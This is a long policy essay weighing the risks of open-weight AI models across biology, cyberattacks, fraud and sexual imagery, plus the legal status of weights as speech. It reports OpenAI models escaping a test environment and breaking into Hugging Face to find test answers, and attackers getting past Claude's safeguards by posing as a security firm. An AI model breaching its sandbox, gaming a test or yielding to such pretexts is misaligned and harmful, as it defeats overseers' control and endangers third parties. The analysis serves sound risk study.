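Suppose a regulator in the same example allows any release that adds no more than $1 million to the yearly loss, and ten models in a row each raise the success rate by one percentage point. Every model passes, but together they triple the yearly loss, from $5 million to $15 million.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines a developer can use to judge a new model: the world before modern AI, or a world that already contains the riskiest models on the market. With the second baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk grows beyond what anyone would have accepted at the start. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep". *marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, adds that a developer can make each increase in risk smaller by spreading it over more releases,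 and that small increases from ten developers add up quickly.

The safety policies of at least six large AI companies already refer to this baseline in some form, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). In some cases, a company may weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly ask a regulator for lower safety standards because another airline had killed more passengers. They also doubt that a company can judge a competitor's model accurately. Microsoft's policy mentions open-weight models among its comparisons, so an open release might add some risk indirectly by giving closed developers a reason to weaken their safeguards.

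The companies reply that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. Under its policy, OpenAI would relax its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would still keep them stronger than the competitor's. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others carry on. A commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar point with a deliberately extreme example, in which two reckless developers already create an 86.4% chance of catastrophe and a third raises it only to 89.3%, because catastrophe is already likely. The original poster accepted that the post's calculation had been too simple.

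The reply works for a developer deciding about one model, but not for a government deciding about a series of them. A government should compare the expected harm with and without a rule. In the example, a rule that stopped all ten releases would prevent losses of $10 million a year, even though each release added only $1 million. But the rule would prevent almost nothing if foreign companies it didn't cover published equally good models at the same pace.

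### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

The largest experiment on AI and laboratory skills tested what AI adds to web search. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received training only in safety and, before the random assignment, in the basics of using AI.

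Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. The AI group had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

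AI seems to have helped people get started. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The AI models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

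The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. The laboratory was already equipped, the materials were in stock, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. AI might help with these missing parts or be useless for them, so the result could understate or overstate how much it would help an attacker. The trial did not test trained biologists either. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the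 worst case.

The trial used only closed models, so it did not compare open weights with anything. But with the classifiers off, the participants had roughly what an open model of the same ability would have given them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and judged its general ability to be level with that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The trial ended four months before GPT-5.2 came out, so people can now download a model that is generally stronger than any the participants used.

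### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. To imitate what a well-equipped attacker might do after the release, OpenAI trained one copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It then compared both with other open and closed models.

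Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Gpt-oss might have slightly raised the best biology ability available from open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well.

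One weakness of the test is that OpenAI wanted to release the model and its own safety group reviewed the results. The test was still demanding, because few attackers could match the training methods of a leading AI company. A more basic weakness is that it compared scores on computer tests, which the laboratory trial suggests can overstate how much a model helps a novice.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured its model against a "moving target" without outside oversight. They write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. The next developer could then compare its own release with those models.

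The evidence on the open models of 2026 is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were correct. According to The Next Web, the safety non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tests of biology and hacking, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the danger from determined attackers, because people who run an open model themselves can remove its safeguards.

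In biology, the open models of 2025 probably added little to what novices could do. That conclusion does not cover the open models of late 2026, or people with training. OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology as a precaution, and if GLM-5.2 matches it in biology as well as in general ability, the reassuring result for gpt-oss no longer applies.

The uncertainty matters more here than for other crimes because one successful attack could be so destructive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is one chance in 10,000 each year that somebody kills a million people with an engineered virus. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, it would add 40 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year no such attack would happen. In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei argued that testing before release, not assumption, should determine whether a particular open model raises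 the risk.

### Cyberattacks: a lag of several months

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from one kind of hacking, the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers had been using other tools to automate this search for years. When the researchers showed faulty code to ChatGPT and to the open-weight Llama 2, both found the flaw. Defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model this way. They assumed, however, that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

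Models have since become much better at hacking, and the best open ones are a few months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder reported a 5.7-month estimate from Lyptus Research. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. The tests differ, so October's higher figure does not show that the gap had begun to widen.

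AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The short tasks range from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert with ten years' experience. In the simulated attack, the model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. An attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for the Claude models that AISI also tested. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but that model did not get as far.

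Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which had reached step 11. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before Moonshot released the weights, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so K3 might well fail against a company that was watching for intruders.

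The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests a harder skill using 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. In the most severe result, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The security company Irregular found K3 much more dependable than earlier open models over long attacks, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records no verified success on its hardest set of problems.

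K3's weaknesses soon mattered less, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai's own tests showed GLM-5.3 about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%. It was still well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against Mythos 5's 78%. Z.ai at first limited the model to selected security partners, but by October Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model for hacking.

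Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on a real problem. Firefox's developers publish repairs to its code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study a repair to find the flaw. With GLM-5.3, the researchers turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack would have required only one click from the victim. Skilled people could already do this, but they are scarce and their time is expensive.

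Open models could add danger even if they lag six months behind closed ones. The government tests compared them with closed models whose outer safeguards had been switched off, but most criminals can get only the public versions, which block or divert many hacking requests. For them, an open model could be the most useful one available. The lag still gives defenders time to use stronger closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can use similarly capable open models without restrictions. How well defenders use that time affects the marginal risk as much as the lag does.

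### Recorded attacks

Attackers have used both closed and open models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude carried out most of the attack work, and the attackers got past its safeguards by posing as a security company running authorised tests. Because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could see the activity, ban the accounts and warn the victims.

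One of the clearest cases involving open weights came a few months earlier, in July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to generate the commands it ran on infected machines. The team linked the malware to APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. In August the security company ESET found ransomware built around gpt-oss-20b, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

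In August 2026 the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An agent is the software that lets a model take actions. Because an open-source agent can run on a closed model, the case is weaker evidence about open weights than an attack known to have used an open-weight model.

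Counting known cases of misuse would not show whether open or closed models are more dangerous. Closed providers keep records and publish reports about the people they ban, while an attacker who runs a model privately may leave no sign of which model it was. Attackers also have reason to prefer the strongest model they can get to carry out their requests, and until recently that was usually a closed one.

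None of these cases proves that an attack would have failed without open weights, but the tests point to a larger added risk than Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024. This risk is probably greatest for small organisations with weak defences and for anyone who is slow to install updates, because the best open models can already attack such organisations and exploit known flaws in outdated software. Well-defended targets still face a greater threat from states and from anyone who gets past the safeguards of a stronger closed model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI expect the added risk from the largest open models to come mainly from attackers with the money and expertise to run them, though others can rent access from a careless host.

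### Fraud and sexual images

Ordinary fraud needs much less ability. A small model on a laptop can write a convincing email that claims to be from someone's bank. So can most closed models, which can't reliably tell such an email from a genuine one. Criminals also have to get the message past spam filters, persuade the victim and collect the money without being caught, so writing it was never their main obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues point out that filters in email services and operating systems work against phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. The 2023 phishing study they assessed did not examine whether open models could defeat those filters.

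Open models do help fraudsters in some ways. A criminal who sends a million messages from a private machine doesn't risk losing an account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also warns that users can remove any hidden marks that a developer builds into a model to identify its text, voices or pictures. This makes fakes harder for platforms to detect and for investigators to trace. But the open models that people have already downloaded offer the same advantages, so a new and larger one probably adds little to the risk of fraud. That judgment is based more on how fraud works than on measurements of losses.

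The evidence is much stronger for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made them with Photoshop for years, and by 2020 users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. Open image models made the problem much worse. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users quickly got around its filter and trained versions to depict particular people. Once someone shares such a version, others can use it without any special skill, and many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Kapoor and colleagues cited several incidents with real victims and concluded that open models added considerable risk here and that good defences would be hard to find.

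Closed services can cause the same harm. In early January 2026, users of xAI's Grok made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children, and the company restricted the feature after governments objected. Stability AI could not restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

For these images, the added danger therefore depends heavily on what open models are compared with. Open image models as a group have added a great deal of harm beyond what people could do with older software or well-guarded closed services. One more image model of similar quality adds much less, because the earlier ones are still in circulation. Limiting new releases would come too late to prevent most of this abuse, and limiting language models such as K3 would hardly affect it. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against the websites that share versions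 trained to produce such images, and against the people who distribute the images.

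## Do open weights help defenders as much as attackers?

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same tool, so it reduces harm overall only if defenders gain more from it. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter think defenders will gain more, but Dario Amodei doubts it.

The letter on Microsoft's website argues that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It also argues that many teams will find and fix more faults than a few closed companies can, as happened with open-source software.

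In the statement published by Anthropic, Amodei replied that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". He worried mainly about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but defending against it would take years even if all went well.

The comparison with open-source software works only partly. People who run an open-source web server want the latest fixes. Outside scrutiny of an open-weight model mostly helps its honest users, because if researchers find a way to make the model refuse to help with attacks, an attacker will keep using the old copy.

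### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. To find out what the agent had done, staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

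The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. It took hours to do what would usually take days, and none of the attack data or credentials left the company.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker had been its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion when the two companies made contact. OpenAI only later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work.

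Nvidia cited the incident when it launched an alliance for open security tools on 27 July, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a defender during an emergency, and that GLM-5.2, an open model some months behind the best, was good enough for a real investigation. This doesn't establish that defenders gain more than attackers overall, because GLM-5.2 would help an attacker just as readily. Hugging Face also had engineers and GPUs that many victims lack. One reader of its report asked whether a smaller organisation could manage with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

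Earlier approval from Anthropic or OpenAI might have prevented the refusals, though Hugging Face would still have had to send its data to another company. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### If both sides have the same model

Suppose attackers and defenders use the same model to search a program for flaws. Each side independently finds a share *p* of them, and the defenders repair everything they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed:

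share open to attack = *p* × (1 − *p*)

This share peaks at 25% when each side finds half the flaws, then falls as both find more. Better tools for everyone would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe developed a fuller version of this argument in 2019, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) builds on their work to examine organisations that are slow to update their systems.

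If defenders repair only a share *r* of what they find, the formula becomes *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Open to attack if defenders repair all they find | Open to attack if they repair one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 47% |
| 90% | 9% | 80% |

When repairs are slow, giving both sides a better model keeps helping the attackers. The example leaves out other defences, such as intrusion detection software, but it shows why the speed of repair matters.

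### How quickly people repair flaws found by AI

The best public figure for open-source software is that about one in eight reported flaws has been repaired. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had told 680 projects about 5,087 flaws found by its models and knew of repairs for 629, or 12%. In late May, the projects had repaired 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. Maintainers are working faster than in the spring, when the security firm Tuskira calculated a rate of 1.5 repairs a day, but the backlog is still growing.

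These figures probably make the backlog look more dangerous than it is. Many reports are recent, some are false alarms, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Claude rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic's records were also inconsistent, with one listing 202 repairs and another 421. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company had withheld details outsiders would need to make sense of its data.

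The cause of the delay, a shortage of people, is less in doubt. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write repairs. Businesses, which can move faster on their own code, used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The shortage weakens the letter's argument about many teams, at least for open-source software, which now has far more reports of flaws than its maintainers can handle. Open models can help write repairs, but so can closed ones, and someone still has to check the result.

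Users then have to install the repair. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a working fix inside a company, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Verizon's annual survey, covered by SecurityWeek, found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time to finish a repair rose from 32 days to 43.

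Attackers are often faster. Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) cites an estimate from the security company Mandiant that attackers begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch exists. AI may also make it riskier to prepare patches in private. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues AI agents can work out an attack from small public clues about a flaw. By October some companies were patching faster than before Mythos, but *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) found that progress was uneven.

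Contests described in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) suggest that AI does not always favour attackers. AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time, and when a defence counted only if it kept the service running, the attackers had no significant advantage. But the agents had just 15 minutes, and a defending agent could change its machine immediately. A hospital has to test a repair first in case it stops equipment from working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, defenders in critical sectors also can't easily adopt AI tools without good evidence that they are reliable. Attackers can use an unreliable tool and try again when it fails.

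### Giving defenders a head start

If repairs take months, defenders benefit most from having a strong model before attackers do. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that giving both sides the same model is already a bad outcome, because attackers can do a great deal of damage before defenders finish their repairs. He adds that defenders used to have more talented people, an advantage that shrinks when attackers can buy skill in the form of AI. In his view, defenders need to be ahead, and open models can make them equal at most.

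Anthropic tried this with Mythos in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out what a head start has to achieve. The chosen defenders must have their protection in place before attackers obtain a comparable model and before the developer releases this one to everybody. If each side's chance of finishing stays constant over time, the chance of success is:

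*d* / (*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*) × *w*))

Here *d* is one divided by the defenders' average time, *a* is one divided by the attackers' average time, and *w* is the length of the head start. Suppose defenders need four months on average and attackers need six months, roughly how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. A six-month head start then succeeds 55% of the time, compared with zero for immediate release. Keeping the model private forever raises the chance only to 60%, because attackers will find another model. Keeping the six-month head start but cutting the defenders' average time to one month raises it to 86%.

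Commey also argues that restriction can backfire, because a foreign intelligence service may be able to steal a closed model, copy its abilities through distillation or buy access through an intermediary, while a small company defending its network cannot. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a closed model, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so publication would have helped a larger share of the defenders. But it would also have helped nearly all the casual attackers, who have no other way to get such a model. The best policy in Commey's analysis ranges from keeping a model closed to publishing it with hardly any safeguards, depending on the numbers chosen.

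### Who counts as a defender?

Someone has to decide which defenders get a head start. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among Anthropic's first partners. Starting with them made sense because a fix to their software protects everyone who uses it. But regional hospitals and foreign ministries also have to defend themselves, and in June the US government allowed Mythos 5 to return only to American organisations on the government's own list.

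The Hugging Face incident shows how easily a list of approved users can leave out someone who belongs on it. A longer list would help, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to gain access by posing as a security company. Open weights avoid leaving defenders out because nobody needs approval, including attackers.

Some defenders can benefit from a closed model without having access to it. In October 2026 Anthropic began letting open-source projects apply for free scans. *Myths in R2Land* (2026), by a programmer who writes as pancake, describes the results for radare2, a tool for analysing software. Pancake applied on the project's behalf and received 372 reports about two weeks later. None was a false alarm, and pancake had already fixed everything an OpenAI tool had found earlier in the year. But pancake maintains more than a million lines of code as a hobby, largely alone, and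 the project's policy is to fix and disclose any known flaw within 24 hours. Anthropic also still chooses which projects to scan.

### Software and biology

| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a weakness | Often hours or days with AI | Little search needed, since people lack immunity to many viruses; making one still takes laboratory work |
| Time to repair it | About two weeks to write a repair to a serious flaw, and three to five months until companies have installed it | Usually many months or years for a new vaccine |
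| Cost to an attacker | A few thousand dollars to find a useful flaw | Uncertain, and dependent on skill, equipment and materials |
| Cost to defenders | Mainly staff time, since copying a repair is almost free | Often hundreds of millions of dollars for one outbreak, and a dose for each person |

A natural outbreak in 2026 gives an idea of how long a biological defence takes. In May, the World Health Organization declared an emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus. *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), by CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemics, reports that two vaccines were in the first phase of human trials by 25 August and that larger trials were still being prepared. This was fast by past standards, and it built on more than ten years of work on related viruses.

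Most of the time needed to get a new vaccine to people now goes into testing it on people, producing it in quantity and delivering it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, and one manufacturer made trial doses against Bundibugyo two weeks after it received the materials. A better model, open or closed, can speed up the design but will do less for the later stages. IPPS, the secretariat that monitors a 100-day target for new vaccines, tests and treatments, warned in January 2026 that preparedness was getting worse (*Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*).

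The evidence therefore supports Amodei's claim that defence is slow. There is less evidence for his claim that a model could make an attack quick and easy. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI had no significant effect on how many completed the central tasks. Practical work may be the hardest part for attackers and defenders alike. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to be safe for millions of people. Defenders can prepare for some attacks without knowing which virus to expect, for example by improving ventilation and stockpiling masks.

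A six-month head start gives a software company like Mozilla time to repair hundreds of flaws before attackers have a comparable model, but in biology it might not be enough time to get a single vaccine approved.

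## Are model weights protected as speech, and would a restriction survive in court?

No American court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The answer affects how strong a reason the government would need to restrict them, but some rules, such as a required safety test before release, would probably survive either way. A ban on publishing every large model would be much easier to challenge.

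The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds federal, state and local governments, but not the European Union, China or a private company such as Hugging Face.

### How courts test a limit on speech

A court first asks whether the First Amendment applies. It covers burning a flag at a protest, for example, but not dropping one into a fire by accident. If the amendment doesn't apply, the law needs only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim, which nearly every law has. If it does apply, the test depends on what the law restricts and why.

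| What the law does | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts something other than speech | Rational basis | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| Restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim, and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary |
| Restricts speech because of its topic or message | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim, and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it |

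Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of a state that bans pictures of cannabis in public service announcements. That ban depends on content, so it would face strict scrutiny and probably fail. A ban on all televised announcements after 10 pm would face only intermediate scrutiny.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979, however, a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published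 similar information. A court order against publishing weights would also be pointless once somebody else had posted them.

### What the encryption cases decided

The best-known precedents come from 1990s export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either the program or the academic paper describing it, so he sued.

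Bernstein wanted to publish source code, the text that programmers write and read. Software translates it into object code, the instructions a processor carries out, which people can hardly read. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too little protection against delay.

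The judges expressed no opinion on object code, because nobody had given them evidence that people used it to communicate. Their ruling also lost its legal force when the court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The rehearing became moot after the government relaxed its rules.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains binding precedent in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people can't. The judges ruled that intermediate scrutiny applied and sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules would pass.

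A third case shows that a court can treat code as speech and still uphold a restriction on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York held that the First Amendment can cover both source code and object code when one programmer uses them to inform another. But it upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law targeted what the code made a computer do.

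The slogan "code is speech" therefore overstates what these cases decided. They established that a program can be a way of communicating, but all of them concerned code that people had written.

### Are weights more like a book or a machine part?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks model weights are more like a machine part than speech. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), he compares a few lines of Python with the weights of the small model they create. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but even an expert can't tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. People share weights mainly so that a computer can use them.

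He accepts that a researcher can learn something from a set of weights, but doesn't think this makes them speech. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing over a new padlock may be the best way to teach somebody how it works, but that doesn't give padlocks First Amendment protection. Otherwise the amendment would cover every object people can learn from.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view. He distinguishes a language model's algorithms, which are instructions the government may regulate fairly freely, from its weights, which are data representing an enormous collection of human writing. Developers choose what goes into that collection and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described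 compiling and curating other people's speech as expressive activity, even when a company does it with algorithms. Paradis sees no reason to treat the makers of language models differently.

Paradis argues that weights don't have to be readable by people to count as speech. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the bits of a digital photograph, yet the First Amendment protects the song and the picture. It also protects instrumental music, so speech doesn't have to state a definite idea. Paradis adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC, so the weights carry a point of view. He limits the argument to language models and excludes models trained on, say, protein structures.

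The comparison with a photograph is only partly convincing. Software that opens a photograph reproduces the picture somebody took, whereas Kimi K3 produces answers that nobody at Moonshot chose or has seen. Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, make this point in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if its user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. The professors regard a general-purpose model as a tool for expression, which gets some protection but less than speech itself.

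Paradis's argument is stronger when developers deliberately shape a model's opinions. If a government banned a set of weights because it disliked the model's political answers, it would be hard to describe the ban as a rule about machinery. Salib and his co-authors agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

The people who use a model have rights too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that "freedom of expression requires access to these tools". Rozenshtein accepts that limits on weights could violate users' rights if they stopped people from using models. But he argued in 2024 that most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud, so they don't need the weights. That is still true of most users, but the companies that host K3 need its weights, and if they lost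 access to them, their customers would lose the model too. Those customers could switch to a closed model, so a court might find the burden on their speech small.

### The 2026 ruling on printable guns

The most important recent decision concerns files for making guns on a 3D printer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes these files. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company and a gun-rights group argued that the files were speech.

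On 12 February 2026, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware ruled against the plaintiffs in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The court held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code (Krause, 2026). Anyone claiming protection must show that people use the particular code to communicate ideas. Judge Cheryl Krause, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that laws against spreading ransomware don't become unconstitutional just because ransomware is code. She rejected the comparison of code to a musical score because a score can't carry out a task by itself.

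Under this test, a court considers the code's technical nature, how people use it, its purpose, what it communicates, and who is communicating with whom. The judges dismissed the case because the company had listed its file types without explaining what the files did or expressed, and had declined a chance to add those details. They did not decide whether the gun files passed the test.

Most of these factors count against weights. Like object code, weights are unreadable, and people usually load them into a computer to get work done. A developer would have a better case if it published a model mainly so researchers could examine its inner workings, and had evidence that they did, than if it uploaded weights for cloud providers to sell. Krause also discussed earlier rulings that treated aeronautical charts as products, even though they contain information. This is a problem for Paradis, because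 calling weights data instead of instructions may not be enough to protect them.

The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*. The *Junger* court accepted that source code is speech and considered its function only when deciding how strictly to review the law. The New Jersey ruling makes function part of the earlier question of whether the First Amendment applies. The lawyers also stress that their client's files "do not self-execute" and need other software and equipment. The same is true of K3's weights, which need a program such as vLLM to run.

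New Jersey at first chose not to respond. Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Supreme Court then ordered the state to reply by 26 October, a step that a single justice can request. By early December, the Court had apparently not decided whether to take the case. A ruling for the company would help developers of open weights, but they would still have to show that weights communicate something.

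### Other lawsuits of 2026

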